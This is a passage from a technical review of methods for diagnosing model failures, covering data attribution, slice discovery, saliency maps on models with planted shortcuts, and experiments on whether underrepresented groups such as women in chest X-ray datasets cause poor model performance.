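| Set to compare with the highest-scoring examples | What a larger effect for the high-scoring set would show |
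|---|---|
| Random examples | The scores contain information about the cause |
| Random examples on the same topic | They identify more than the topic |
| The best matches from BM25 | They add something to a keyword search |
| Examples that fit the developer's explanation | The explanation leaves out something important |

Each set needs enough runs to separate its effect from the noise of retraining. At 12 runs per condition, as in the bad-advice study, testing the high-scoring set, the four alternatives and the unchanged dataset would take 72 runs. That is practical for fine-tuning but not for training a large language model from scratch. Vary and colleagues have shown that correcting for training noise greatly reduces the compute needed to estimate the linear datamodeling score, so part of this testing could take less compute.

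Whether attribution is worth using also depends on how much computation it takes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that researchers should judge a method by how much it improves decisions about data, compared with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. By that standard, a method that beats BM25 slightly but takes a thousand times as much computation is not an improvement.

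None of these comparisons would test whether attribution scores can reveal a gap in the training data, because they all remove data that is present. A variation on Sindlinger and colleagues' design could test this. Researchers would remove 95% of the sentences with a property, instead of all of them, and confirm that the model then fails on that property. They would check whether the few remaining sentences rank near the top by attribution score for those failures, as the four remaining children did in Koh and Liang's hospital data. Then they would give the scores to people who don't know what is missing, ask them to name it, and retrain the model with the data those people request.

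## Do people draw correct conclusions from slices and saliency maps?

In two detailed studies, from 2022 and 2023, researchers showed people slices or saliency maps from the tools of the time, without telling them what was wrong with the model, and then checked their conclusions. About half of the descriptions people wrote of failing groups were correct. Saliency maps did not lead people to reject models with shortcuts that nobody had mentioned to them.

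### Describing a slice in words

Johnson and colleagues trained a network to recognise objects in photographs from COCO. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on test photographs of airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and took four slices per object from each method. For comparison, they made groups of randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs with the errors marked. The students didn't know which method had produced each group. For each group, they described a kind of photograph on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza.

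The researchers then searched the test set for photographs that fitted each description, including ones the network got right. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a sample of photographs of the same object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to check (at least 15), and 51% of those 136 descriptions were correct.

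| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs out of 20 that fitted the description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The students found PlaneSpot's slices much easier to describe than random errors, but their descriptions of the slices were not significantly more likely to be correct.

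The percentages depend on how the researchers checked the descriptions. When they used accuracy on all photographs of the object as the baseline, instead of accuracy on a sample, 37% of the descriptions counted as correct. With a different way of searching for matching photographs, 68% did. Domino did best and random errors did worst in every version. The judgment of any single description is also uncertain. If the network has 70% accuracy on 15 photographs, the standard error is about 12 points, more than half of the 20-point threshold.

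In this study, a description counts as correct if the network does worse on the group it describes. The researchers did not check whether the training set had few such photographs, so probably fewer than 51% of the descriptions would lead a developer to a real gap in the training data. They also couldn't check 44 descriptions, many of which probably concern rare kinds of photograph, the kinds of most interest to a developer looking for gaps.

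### Why a convincing slice can be wrong

Johnson and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of the photographs in a slice a description fitted and whether the description was correct, with a correlation of 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

Their explanation, which Plumb and colleagues illustrated with zebras, is that slice discovery methods select for errors. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of foxes in the rain, and the fox-and-dog classifier is right on 80% of them, the same as for foxes in general, so it makes 40 errors in the rain. A method that searches for similar photographs with a high error rate could return 20 of these photographs, including 16 of the errors. Every photograph in the slice shows a fox in the rain, and the classifier is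 right on only 20% of them. A developer would naturally conclude that the classifier fails in the rain, and might collect more rainy photographs. But 20 rainy photographs chosen at random would contain about four errors, no more than 20 photographs of other foxes.

The developer can find the mistake by measuring accuracy on all 200 photographs, or on new ones. Measuring it on only the 180 photographs outside the slice would mislead in the other direction. They contain the remaining 24 errors, so accuracy on them is 87%.

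People also disagree about what a slice shows. Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. More than one description of a slice can be true, but the developer would collect different photographs depending on which one they followed.

### Saliency maps of models with planted shortcuts

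Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested saliency maps on models with known shortcuts. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They created each shortcut by marking the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model relied on the mark, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model a shortcut model if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class, and an ordinary model if fewer than 10% did.

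They then compared pairs of saliency maps with an index of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used the index for three measures:

- Known signal compares a shortcut model's map of a marked image with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. A high value means that the method finds the shortcut when the image contains it.
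- Cause for concern compares the maps that a shortcut model and an ordinary model produce for an unmarked image. A high value means that a developer who has only unmarked images would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps of a marked image. A high value means that a map could suggest a shortcut in a model that doesn't use it.

These are the values for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Known signal, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, blur | False alarm, blur |
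|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image. Guided backpropagation scored highest, but its maps changed least between the two models. This fits the earlier finding that the method works much like an edge detector, which would outline a tag whether or not the model used it. None of the methods detected the blur, even though the researchers knew where it was.

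The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. They are low for three of the methods, so the maps of unmarked images differed between the two models. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reliably warn of an unknown shortcut. A developer usually has only one model, so can't see the difference. Comparing two ordinary models would help show how much of the difference comes from the shortcut.

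More recent work suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it appeared on none. The networks trained with the shortcut relied on it, and their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

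Five saliency methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance in all three kinds of network. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training or had appeared equally often on cats and dogs explained only 2% to 3%. A network may have to process a watermark to recognise the animal underneath, so highlighting it isn't necessarily a mistake, but a highlighted watermark is very weak evidence of a shortcut.

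A saliency map that has nothing to do with the model could be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict the answers of a biased husky-and-wolf classifier. Those who saw maps that marked the eye-catching parts of each image, regardless of the classifier, predicted its answers less well than people who saw no explanation.

### Deciding whether to trust a model

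Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts.

One group of participants saw SmoothGrad maps. A second group saw concept tests, which measure how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. A third group saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

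| Explanation | Ordinary model, no warning | Ordinary model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who received no warning did not reject the shortcut models, whichever explanation they saw. All three explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is only neutral. Influential training images also lowered the rating of ordinary models to 3, which suggests that these images made people less sure of any model. Among participants who received a warning, only those with concept tests rejected the shortcut models.

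Concept tests reveal a shortcut only if someone suspects the right concept. On the hand X-rays, tests of ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish models that used the shortcut from models that didn't. Training-image rankings were similarly limited, because the developer had to start from a test image that carried the mark. With such an image, more of the top-ranked training images carried the mark when the model relied on it. The rankings could also give false reassurance, because more of the top-ranked images belonged to the correct class when the model used the shortcut. The researchers computed influence on a simpler model that imitated the network, so the ranking results are weaker evidence about influence functions applied to the network itself.

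The results look much worse than those of the LIME study with wolves and snow, but that was an easier case.

Some recent studies still measure whether people like an explanation rather than whether they understand the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification, but a misleading map could score well on both.

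### Language models as describers

In newer tools, a language model rather than a person often describes the failures. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested this on failures they already knew about. They grouped test questions by labels such as school subject and kept the groups in which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They then tried several methods of describing these groups from the model's errors. Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched the groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), and its ratings agreed closely with a person's.

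The simplest method, which showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers at once, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and dataset. IntegrAI, which clusters the errors before describing them, scored between 2.4 and 3.1. According to Stringham and colleagues, descriptions with a score of 3 often leave out something important and can mislead people. The scores measure only how well a method recovers known failures, so a method could add any number of false descriptions without lowering its score. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and current ones may do better.

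The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built for GH-ESD takes false descriptions into account. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's hypotheses as related to a real failure type, compared with 36% of HiBug2's tag combinations. GH-ESD's test for a rising error rate rejected the plausible-sounding hypothesis "very distant cars". However, the test uses the steepest rise in any part of the data, so an unrelated hypothesis has several chances to pass. A version that corrects for multiple tests performed about equally well.

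A language model can also generate an unfounded explanation for a failure. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in which one model answers questions about the area around an object detector's error, and another generates follow-up questions and an explanation. If a car detector mistakes barrels in a motorcycle sidecar for a car, the explanation might give the sidecar as the cause. These models receive only the image and the detector's result, with no information about how the detector reached it. Konforti and colleagues object to such descriptions for this reason. The tool does let experts correct the explanations and test their own ideas by creating new slices.

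People can make mistakes when they apply even a good description to new cases. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to predict when a language model would fail on 20 multiple-choice questions, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 people improved. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they matched these questions to descriptions that didn't clearly apply. No group answered twice without the teaching, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A developer who collects photographs to fit a description could make the same kind of error.

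### Patterns that arise by chance

Language models can propose hundreds of descriptions, and some will fit the errors by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS to filter these out. The developer lists yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. On the discovery set, JANUS calculates each property's lift, which is the error rate on questions with the property minus the rate on the others.

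JANUS then creates decoys by taking real properties and shuffling their yes-or-no values across the questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the original property did, but any relation it has to the errors is due to chance. If there are $L$ properties and $K$ decoys, and $R(\tau)$ properties and $D(\tau)$ decoys have a lift of at least $\tau$ in either direction, the estimated share of false discoveries is

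$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}.$$

Suppose six of ten properties and eight of 200 decoys reach a threshold. Since 4% of the decoys reach it, we would expect 0.4 of the ten properties to do so by chance. Dividing 0.4 by six gives an estimate of 6.7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no more than 10%. It confirms a property if the lift on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least ten points.

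Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Number of questions | Properties tested | Properties confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up codes in linked tables | 160 | 10 | 6 |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) | 150 | 7 | 0 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 115 | 41 | 0 |

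The researchers had designed some table questions to be harder than others. The harder ones required three lookups to get from a project to its code and had an error rate of 65%, while the easier ones required one lookup and had an error rate of 7.5%. Five of the six confirmed properties involve this difference, so they are closer to one finding than to five.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a lift of at least ten points on the discovery set. Only one exceeded the threshold set by the decoys, and it failed on the holdout set, where its lift fell from 36 points to 5. A developer who reported every lift of at least ten points would have given 20 explanations for the model's errors, most of them probably wrong or exaggerated.

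JANUS also misses many real patterns in samples this small. In simulations, it confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it needed a difference of at least 36 points to succeed about 80% of the time. The zeros in the table therefore don't mean that the model's errors are random.

JANUS can also have a high false-positive rate. In simulations based on LongBench v2 with no real patterns, it confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of audits, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. With 41 properties and only 100 decoys, a single property can pass only if no decoy matches its lift, but this can easily happen by chance. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate to about 4%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure confirmed the same six properties of the table questions as JANUS, so a developer can use it instead.

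### Using the tools to generate hypotheses

Supporters of these tools can reply that slices and maps are meant to suggest hypotheses, not prove them. Domino did well by that standard, since nearly three quarters of the descriptions from its slices were correct, compared with about a third of those from random errors. Johnson and colleagues checked each description by looking through at most 80 photographs, which is much less work than collecting 2,000 new ones. But even with Domino, a developer who skipped the check would have acted on a wrong description about a quarter of the time.

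A good check of a slice starts with several people describing it separately. The developer then collects new photographs that fit each description, without knowing which ones the model gets right, and compares the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar photographs. A hundred photographs per description would reduce the standard error from about 12 points to under 5. Johnson and colleagues also suggest looking for counterexamples. In the rain example, these would be the many wet foxes that the classifier recognises. If the developer tests 20 false descriptions at the usual 5% significance level, about one will pass by chance, so the developer also has to account for the number of tests.

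To test for a suspected shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the saliency map of an image that contains the feature, for the class that the feature favours. The results from Clark and colleagues suggest that this isn't enough. For a more direct check, the developer could do what Adebayo and colleagues did to confirm their shortcuts, and paste the fence post into 200 photographs that the classifier calls dogs. If the classifier then calls 170 of them foxes, it relies on the post, but if it calls only five of them foxes, it probably doesn't, even if the saliency maps highlight the post.

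This check works only if someone already suspects the post. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a way to look for shortcuts in the training images instead. The researchers trained a classifier to tell sheep from cows, with a red patch as a shortcut for sheep. The classifier then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A saliency map of one of these errors couldn't show the missing patch. But when the researchers mapped which pixels mattered in the training image that most influenced the error, the patch stood out. They knew about the patch in advance, so their experiment doesn't show whether a developer who didn't know would draw the right conclusion.

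## When is underrepresentation the cause of a group's poor results?

A developer may know that a classifier does badly on night photographs but not whether this is because the training data contains too few of them. The direct test is to change the group's share of the training data, retrain, and see whether the model's results on that group change. Researchers have done this with chest X-rays, where models often diagnose a disease more accurately in one sex than in the other. They have tested at least three explanations for that gap, starting with underrepresentation.

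### The gap between men and women in chest X-rays

In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues varied the proportion of women in the data used to train image classifiers. According to Olesen and colleagues, the classifiers did better on either sex when more of the training images came from that sex. But some gaps remained when the training data had equal numbers of men and women, and classifiers still did badly on some groups when all the training data came from that group.

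In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on two public datasets, NIH and CheXpert. Some patients in NIH had more than a hundred X-rays, so the researchers used only one per patient. They trained models on sets of equal size in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the patients were women, and tested every model on equal numbers of men and women. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it.

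Each sex's share of the training images affected the scores, strongly for some diseases, but it couldn't account for all of the gaps between men and women. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the sex with more training images didn't always score higher. With pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), men scored higher than women on NIH even when the model had trained only on women, while women scored higher on CheXpert.

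Another suggested cause is that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in an X-ray, which might make disease harder to see in women. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Scores fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap between them did not close. The reversal between the two datasets is also hard to reconcile with an anatomical cause.

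They then tested each dataset's pneumothorax models on the other dataset. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, whichever dataset the model had trained on. This suggests that much of the gap came from the test images or their labels. Wrong labels may have contributed, because software extracted the labels from written reports and could record "no change from previous" as "no finding".

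### Chest drains

Olesen and colleagues found a third explanation through slice discovery. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in the image often means someone has already diagnosed the disease. In both datasets and for both sexes, the models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

Drains were not equally common in men and women:

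| Patients with a drain (%) | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5 | 50.2 |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0 | 14.7 |
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5 | 42.8 |

On CheXpert, a model that predicted pneumothorax only from drains would have an AUROC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because a larger share of men than women without a pneumothorax have a drain and would be wrongly flagged. On NIH, a larger share of men than women with a pneumothorax have a drain, which would tend to favour men. Drains could therefore explain why the gap reverses between the datasets, which is hard to explain by training share or anatomy. We can't calculate the AUROCs for NIH because it has no drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax.

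Olesen and colleagues tested models on two versions of the CheXpert test set, one with chest drains as common in each sex as they naturally were and one with drains equally common in men and women. The difference in AUROC between the sexes was significant on the first version (p < 0.001) but not on the second (p > 0.1). The models had been trained on equal numbers of men and women, so a shortage of women could not have caused the difference on the first version.

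They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap. The result is good evidence that the gap depends on which patients in the test set have drains, but it leaves several things open:

- A p-value above 0.1 doesn't mean that the gap is zero. If equalising the drains meant leaving images out, the scores also became noisier. An estimate of how much the gap shrank, with its uncertainty, would be more informative than two separate significance tests.
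- Patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways that also affect the diagnosis. The best and worst slices differed in the patients' other diseases too, and Olesen and colleagues did not pursue this.
- They changed only the test set. A model trained without the shortcut might still do better on one sex.
- The test used CheXpert, whereas the large gaps in the cross-dataset comparison by Weng and colleagues appeared on NIH.

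If the drain explanation is right, the training data has too few X-rays of pneumothorax before treatment and too few of drains in patients without a pneumothorax, rather than too few X-rays of women. Collecting more X-rays of women from the same hospitals would mostly add images with the same link between drains and pneumothorax.

Olesen and colleagues found a similar pattern for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, where the suspicious objects were heart monitor wires. Among patients without the disease, wires appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst slice and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with the disease, wires appeared in 50% of those from the worst slice and 99% of those from the best. We would expect this pattern if the model treated wires as a sign of disease, but Olesen and colleagues did not test whether wires explain the difference between men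 and women.

### Facts that a model has rarely or never read

The evidence that underrepresentation causes poor results is much stronger when a model has to learn individual facts. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues reported that language models recall facts about a person or thing more reliably the more often that name appears in their training text, and that rare names remain difficult even for large models. This is a correlation, and common names differ from rare ones in other ways, such as the variety of texts that mention them. Experiments that remove text from the training data provide better evidence.

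In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small English language model and continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They chose 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton, and removed text about them from the Persian data. In one version they deleted every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton. In a stricter version they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject, so the model never read about Einstein in Persian. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of text at random but kept every sentence about the chosen subjects and objects.

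The model had to choose the right answer from five. In the harder test, the wrong answers were plausible, such as other cities where Einstein might have died. With the stricter removal, the model failed in Persian on a large majority of the facts it had learned in English. Deleting only the sentences with both halves of a fact, about 0.6% of the Persian text, left enough information for the model to learn from. This may partly explain why the filtered models of Sindlinger and colleagues could still answer so many questions, since their filter kept sentences that mentioned only a very common name.

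Frequency in the English data mattered too. Subjects from Persian culture were far rarer in that data than internationally famous ones, and facts about them hardly transferred to Persian. Facts about the most frequent Persian subjects transferred moderately well. Oji and colleagues conclude that a fact transfers only if its subject is common in the English text, but that frequency alone isn't enough.

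Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether people, places and other named entities had been replaced with placeholders throughout the training text. On a test of general facts with no supporting text, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 3.9% when trained on placeholders, while its partner scored 34.7%. When the necessary text accompanied the question, the model trained on placeholders did slightly better than its partner, at 48.5% against 43.2%, so it had not become worse at language in general.

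The size of the fall is hard to interpret, however, because Cohen and colleagues also mask names at test time. No model can answer from memory where "PERSON1" was born, so some of the fall may come from the masked questions and not from what the model failed to learn. Oji and colleagues avoid this problem because their questions contain the real names.

Both experiments remove a kind of text almost completely, so they show the effect of absence more directly than the effect of rarity. They also concern facts that a model can't work out from other examples. Reading about where other physicists died doesn't reveal where Einstein did. A collapsed lung, by contrast, probably looks much the same in men and women, so a model can learn to recognise it in one sex from images of the other. Whether a model needs examples from a small group may depend on how much it can learn about that group from examples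 of other groups.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues make a similar idea measurable with latent separation, the distance between two groups with the same label in a model's internal representation. They propose that a group's results depend on its share of the training data only to the extent that the model separates the groups. If night foxes and daytime foxes produce the same activations, training on either kind teaches the final layer the same thing.

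Their main measure is the total variation distance. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of two groups' activations, it is the largest difference between the groups' probabilities of falling in any region $S$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_S\,|\mu(S)-\nu(S)|.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose one activation is low for 50% of daytime foxes, medium for 30% and high for 20%, while the figures for night foxes are 30%, 30% and 40%. The distance for this activation is 0.2, because the share of foxes with a high activation is 20 percentage points larger at night.

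Alloula and colleagues proved a limit on how much a group's share can matter. They consider two models that use the same representation and differ only in their final layers, which trained on different mixes of the groups. If the distance between the groups is at most $\varepsilon$ for each label, then for either group $a$

$$|\mathrm{Acc}'(a)-\mathrm{Acc}''(a)|\le 2\varepsilon+|\mathrm{Acc}'-\mathrm{Acc}''|.$$

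$\mathrm{Acc}'$ and $\mathrm{Acc}''$ are the two models' overall accuracies, and accuracy here means the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

A final layer in effect draws a boundary around the activations it labels "fox". If the activations for night foxes and for foxes in general have almost the same distribution, nearly the same fraction of each will fall inside the boundary, wherever it lies. Each model's accuracy on night photographs is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its overall accuracy. If $\varepsilon=0.02$ and overall accuracy changes by half a point, accuracy at night can change by at most 4.5 points.

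When separation is low, the group's share of the training data hardly matters, but when separation is high, the share may or may not matter. The bound also can't rule out underrepresentation when a group is doing badly, because, as Sohoni and colleagues argued, a gap in accuracy itself implies separation. If the 30-point difference between day and night in the camera example holds for accuracy averaged over the two labels, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3, so the bound allows accuracy at night to change by 60 points or more. Whatever the size of the gap, the bound allows a change large enough to close it.

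### Experiments on latent separation

The evidence that the hypothesis explains poor results therefore comes from experiments. In the simplest one, Alloula and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, with half of the digits coloured red and half green. Colour is irrelevant to this task, but the network does have to distinguish a 3 from an 8. In the network's representation, low and high digits were about twice as far apart as red and green ones, which were no further apart than randomly chosen groups.

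When the researchers retrained the final layer on datasets with fewer high digits, accuracy on high digits fell sharply. Accuracy on low digits also fell sharply when the datasets had fewer of them. Changing the share of red or green digits made almost no difference. All of these groups started with equal shares, equal accuracy and equal numbers of odd and even digits, so none of those properties could explain the difference between them.

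The real datasets were chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. Here are some of the slopes of accuracy against share when the researchers retrained the whole network:

| Data | Groups | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the photograph | 0.129 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 |
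| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.003 |
| All three | Random groups | −0.010 to 0.008 |

The slopes for random groups give an idea of the noise. On chest X-rays, where the random slope was 0.000, the slopes for sex and race were close to zero, while those for view and scanner were clearly larger. The loss changed about twice as steeply between shares of 0% and 10%, and between 90% and 100%, as it did over the whole range. For a group such as the night photographs, which make up 5% of the data, a slope measured over the full range could therefore understate how much the first few extra photographs would reduce the loss.

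In all three datasets, latent separation correlated with how sensitive a group's loss was to its share of the training data. The correlation also held when the researchers retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, ranging from 0.33 to 0.93. Loss changed about ten times as steeply with training from scratch as with retraining only the final layer, so the small effects in the final-layer experiments shouldn't reassure a developer who is training a new model.

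These correlations are based on few data points: ten pairs of groups for the X-rays, six for the comments and five for the skin lesions. With five points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### Rival explanations of sensitivity

Developers usually expect extra data to help groups that were rare in the original training data, that the model handles badly, or that have an uneven mix of labels. Alloula and colleagues tested whether each of these properties predicted how much the loss changed with a group's share:

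| Correlation with | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original share | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Original accuracy | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Label imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

No explanation worked in all three datasets, but original accuracy was a significant predictor for the X-rays and the comments, and label imbalance was an excellent one for the comments. Latent separation also predicted sensitivity there, so we can't tell from the comments which of these properties was responsible. The digits are better evidence because the researchers had made the rival properties equal.

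They also intervened on separation directly. During the initial training of a chest X-ray model, they added a penalty that pulled the average activations of frontal and side views together. They then measured five pairs of groups that had been far apart:

| | Ordinary model | Model with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latent separation | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Slope of accuracy against share | 0.010 | 0.000 |
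| Overall accuracy | 0.794 | 0.737 |

The slope disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts, but it had been only 0.010, and the penalty lowered overall accuracy by almost six points. A model that has learned less about the disease might respond less to any change in its data. A useful control would be a different penalty that lowers accuracy by the same amount but keeps the groups separate. Alloula and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

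### Two radiology models

A more practical test used two existing models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. The researchers measured how far apart groups of chest X-rays were in each model before training it on the new task. Groups defined by how the image was taken were furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex.

As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the new training data by type of image helped most. Balancing by view or scanner raised the groups' average accuracy by two to three points in both models, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. A developer could have used the measurements to decide which images to collect before paying for any.

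This fits the sequence of chest X-ray studies, in which equal numbers of men and women did not remove the gap in results between them. The images do contain information about a patient's sex. In experiments by Jones and Glocker, a classifier trained to identify sex from the same collection of chest X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.986. But a disease model may make little use of that information.

The two properties point to different risks. In Jones and Glocker's relabelling experiment, wrong labels did more damage when a group was easy to identify, so for women's chest X-rays, wrong labels may be a bigger risk than a modest shortage of images.

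### Limits of the separation measure

Estimating the distance between two distributions with hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of data. Alloula and colleagues instead measure it for one activation at a time and average the results. This misses differences that appear only in combinations of activations, so the average can be lower than the true $\varepsilon$ in the bound. Small samples raise the estimate. In the skin dataset, where the smallest group had 60 images, even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart. A developer should therefore compare any measured separation with that of random groups of the same size.

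The experiments also kept the dataset size fixed, so every image added from one group replaced an image from the other. A developer who collects 2,000 night photographs would normally keep all the daytime ones. Alloula and colleagues leave the case of adding images without removing any to future work, along with tasks that have more than two labels and attributes with more than two groups. They also warn that a flat slope for "white" and "non-white" patients doesn't show that ethnicity is irrelevant, because such broad groups can hide differences within them.

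### The number of positive examples

The effect of a group's share of the training data can depend on how many labelled examples the developer has. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They used images from only patients under 60, only those 60 and over, or a mixture. Within each comparison, the training sets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

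The table gives the average precision of EVA-X-B, a model specialised in chest X-rays, tested on patients of all ages. Average precision is high if the model ranks patients with the disease above the others. The figures for older patients were calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

| Patients in the training set | 100 positive examples | 500 positive examples |
|---|---|---|
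| Under 60 | 0.596 | 0.670 |
| 60 and over | 0.643 | 0.655 |
| Mixed | 0.538 | 0.654 |

With 100 positive examples, training on older patients worked better than training on younger ones, but with 500, training on younger patients worked slightly better. For DINOv3-B, a general image model, the advantage on the same task shifted towards older patients instead. On the retina photographs, it shifted towards older patients for both models. An experiment with one model and one number of labels could therefore lead a developer to collect the wrong data for a different model or number of labels.

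The size of these effects is uncertain. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from the choice of test patients, but not the variation between training runs. With 100 positive examples, the mixed set did worse than either of the groups it combined, an odd result that suggests chance in training may have played a part. The number of negative examples also stayed at 5,000, so adding positive examples raised their proportion from 2% to 9%. Some of the changes may come from that proportion and not from the number of positive examples.

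### Comparing shares and scores without changing the data

Researchers often just compare each group's score with its share of an existing dataset. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) does this for a model trained separately on three chest X-ray datasets. Each cell gives the group's share of the data, followed by its AUROC.

| Group | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
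|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.4%, 0.798 | 45.4%, 0.901 | 52.9%, 0.913 |
| Men | 65.6%, 0.853 | 54.6%, 0.933 | 47.1%, 0.958 |
| Under 40 | 19.1%, 0.597 | 31.8%, 0.851 | 6.3%, 0.682 |
| 40 to 64 | 48.6%, 0.883 | 56.3%, 0.938 | 31.1%, 0.966 |
| 65 and over | 32.3%, 0.746 | 11.9%, 0.612 | 62.6%, 0.824 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that performance "aligns closely" with each group's share of the data. The results on CheXpert and NIH mostly fit this conclusion, but those on PadChest do not. Women are the majority in PadChest, yet performance is lower for them than for men. Patients aged 65 and over account for twice as many images as those aged 40 to 64, but performance is much lower for the older group.

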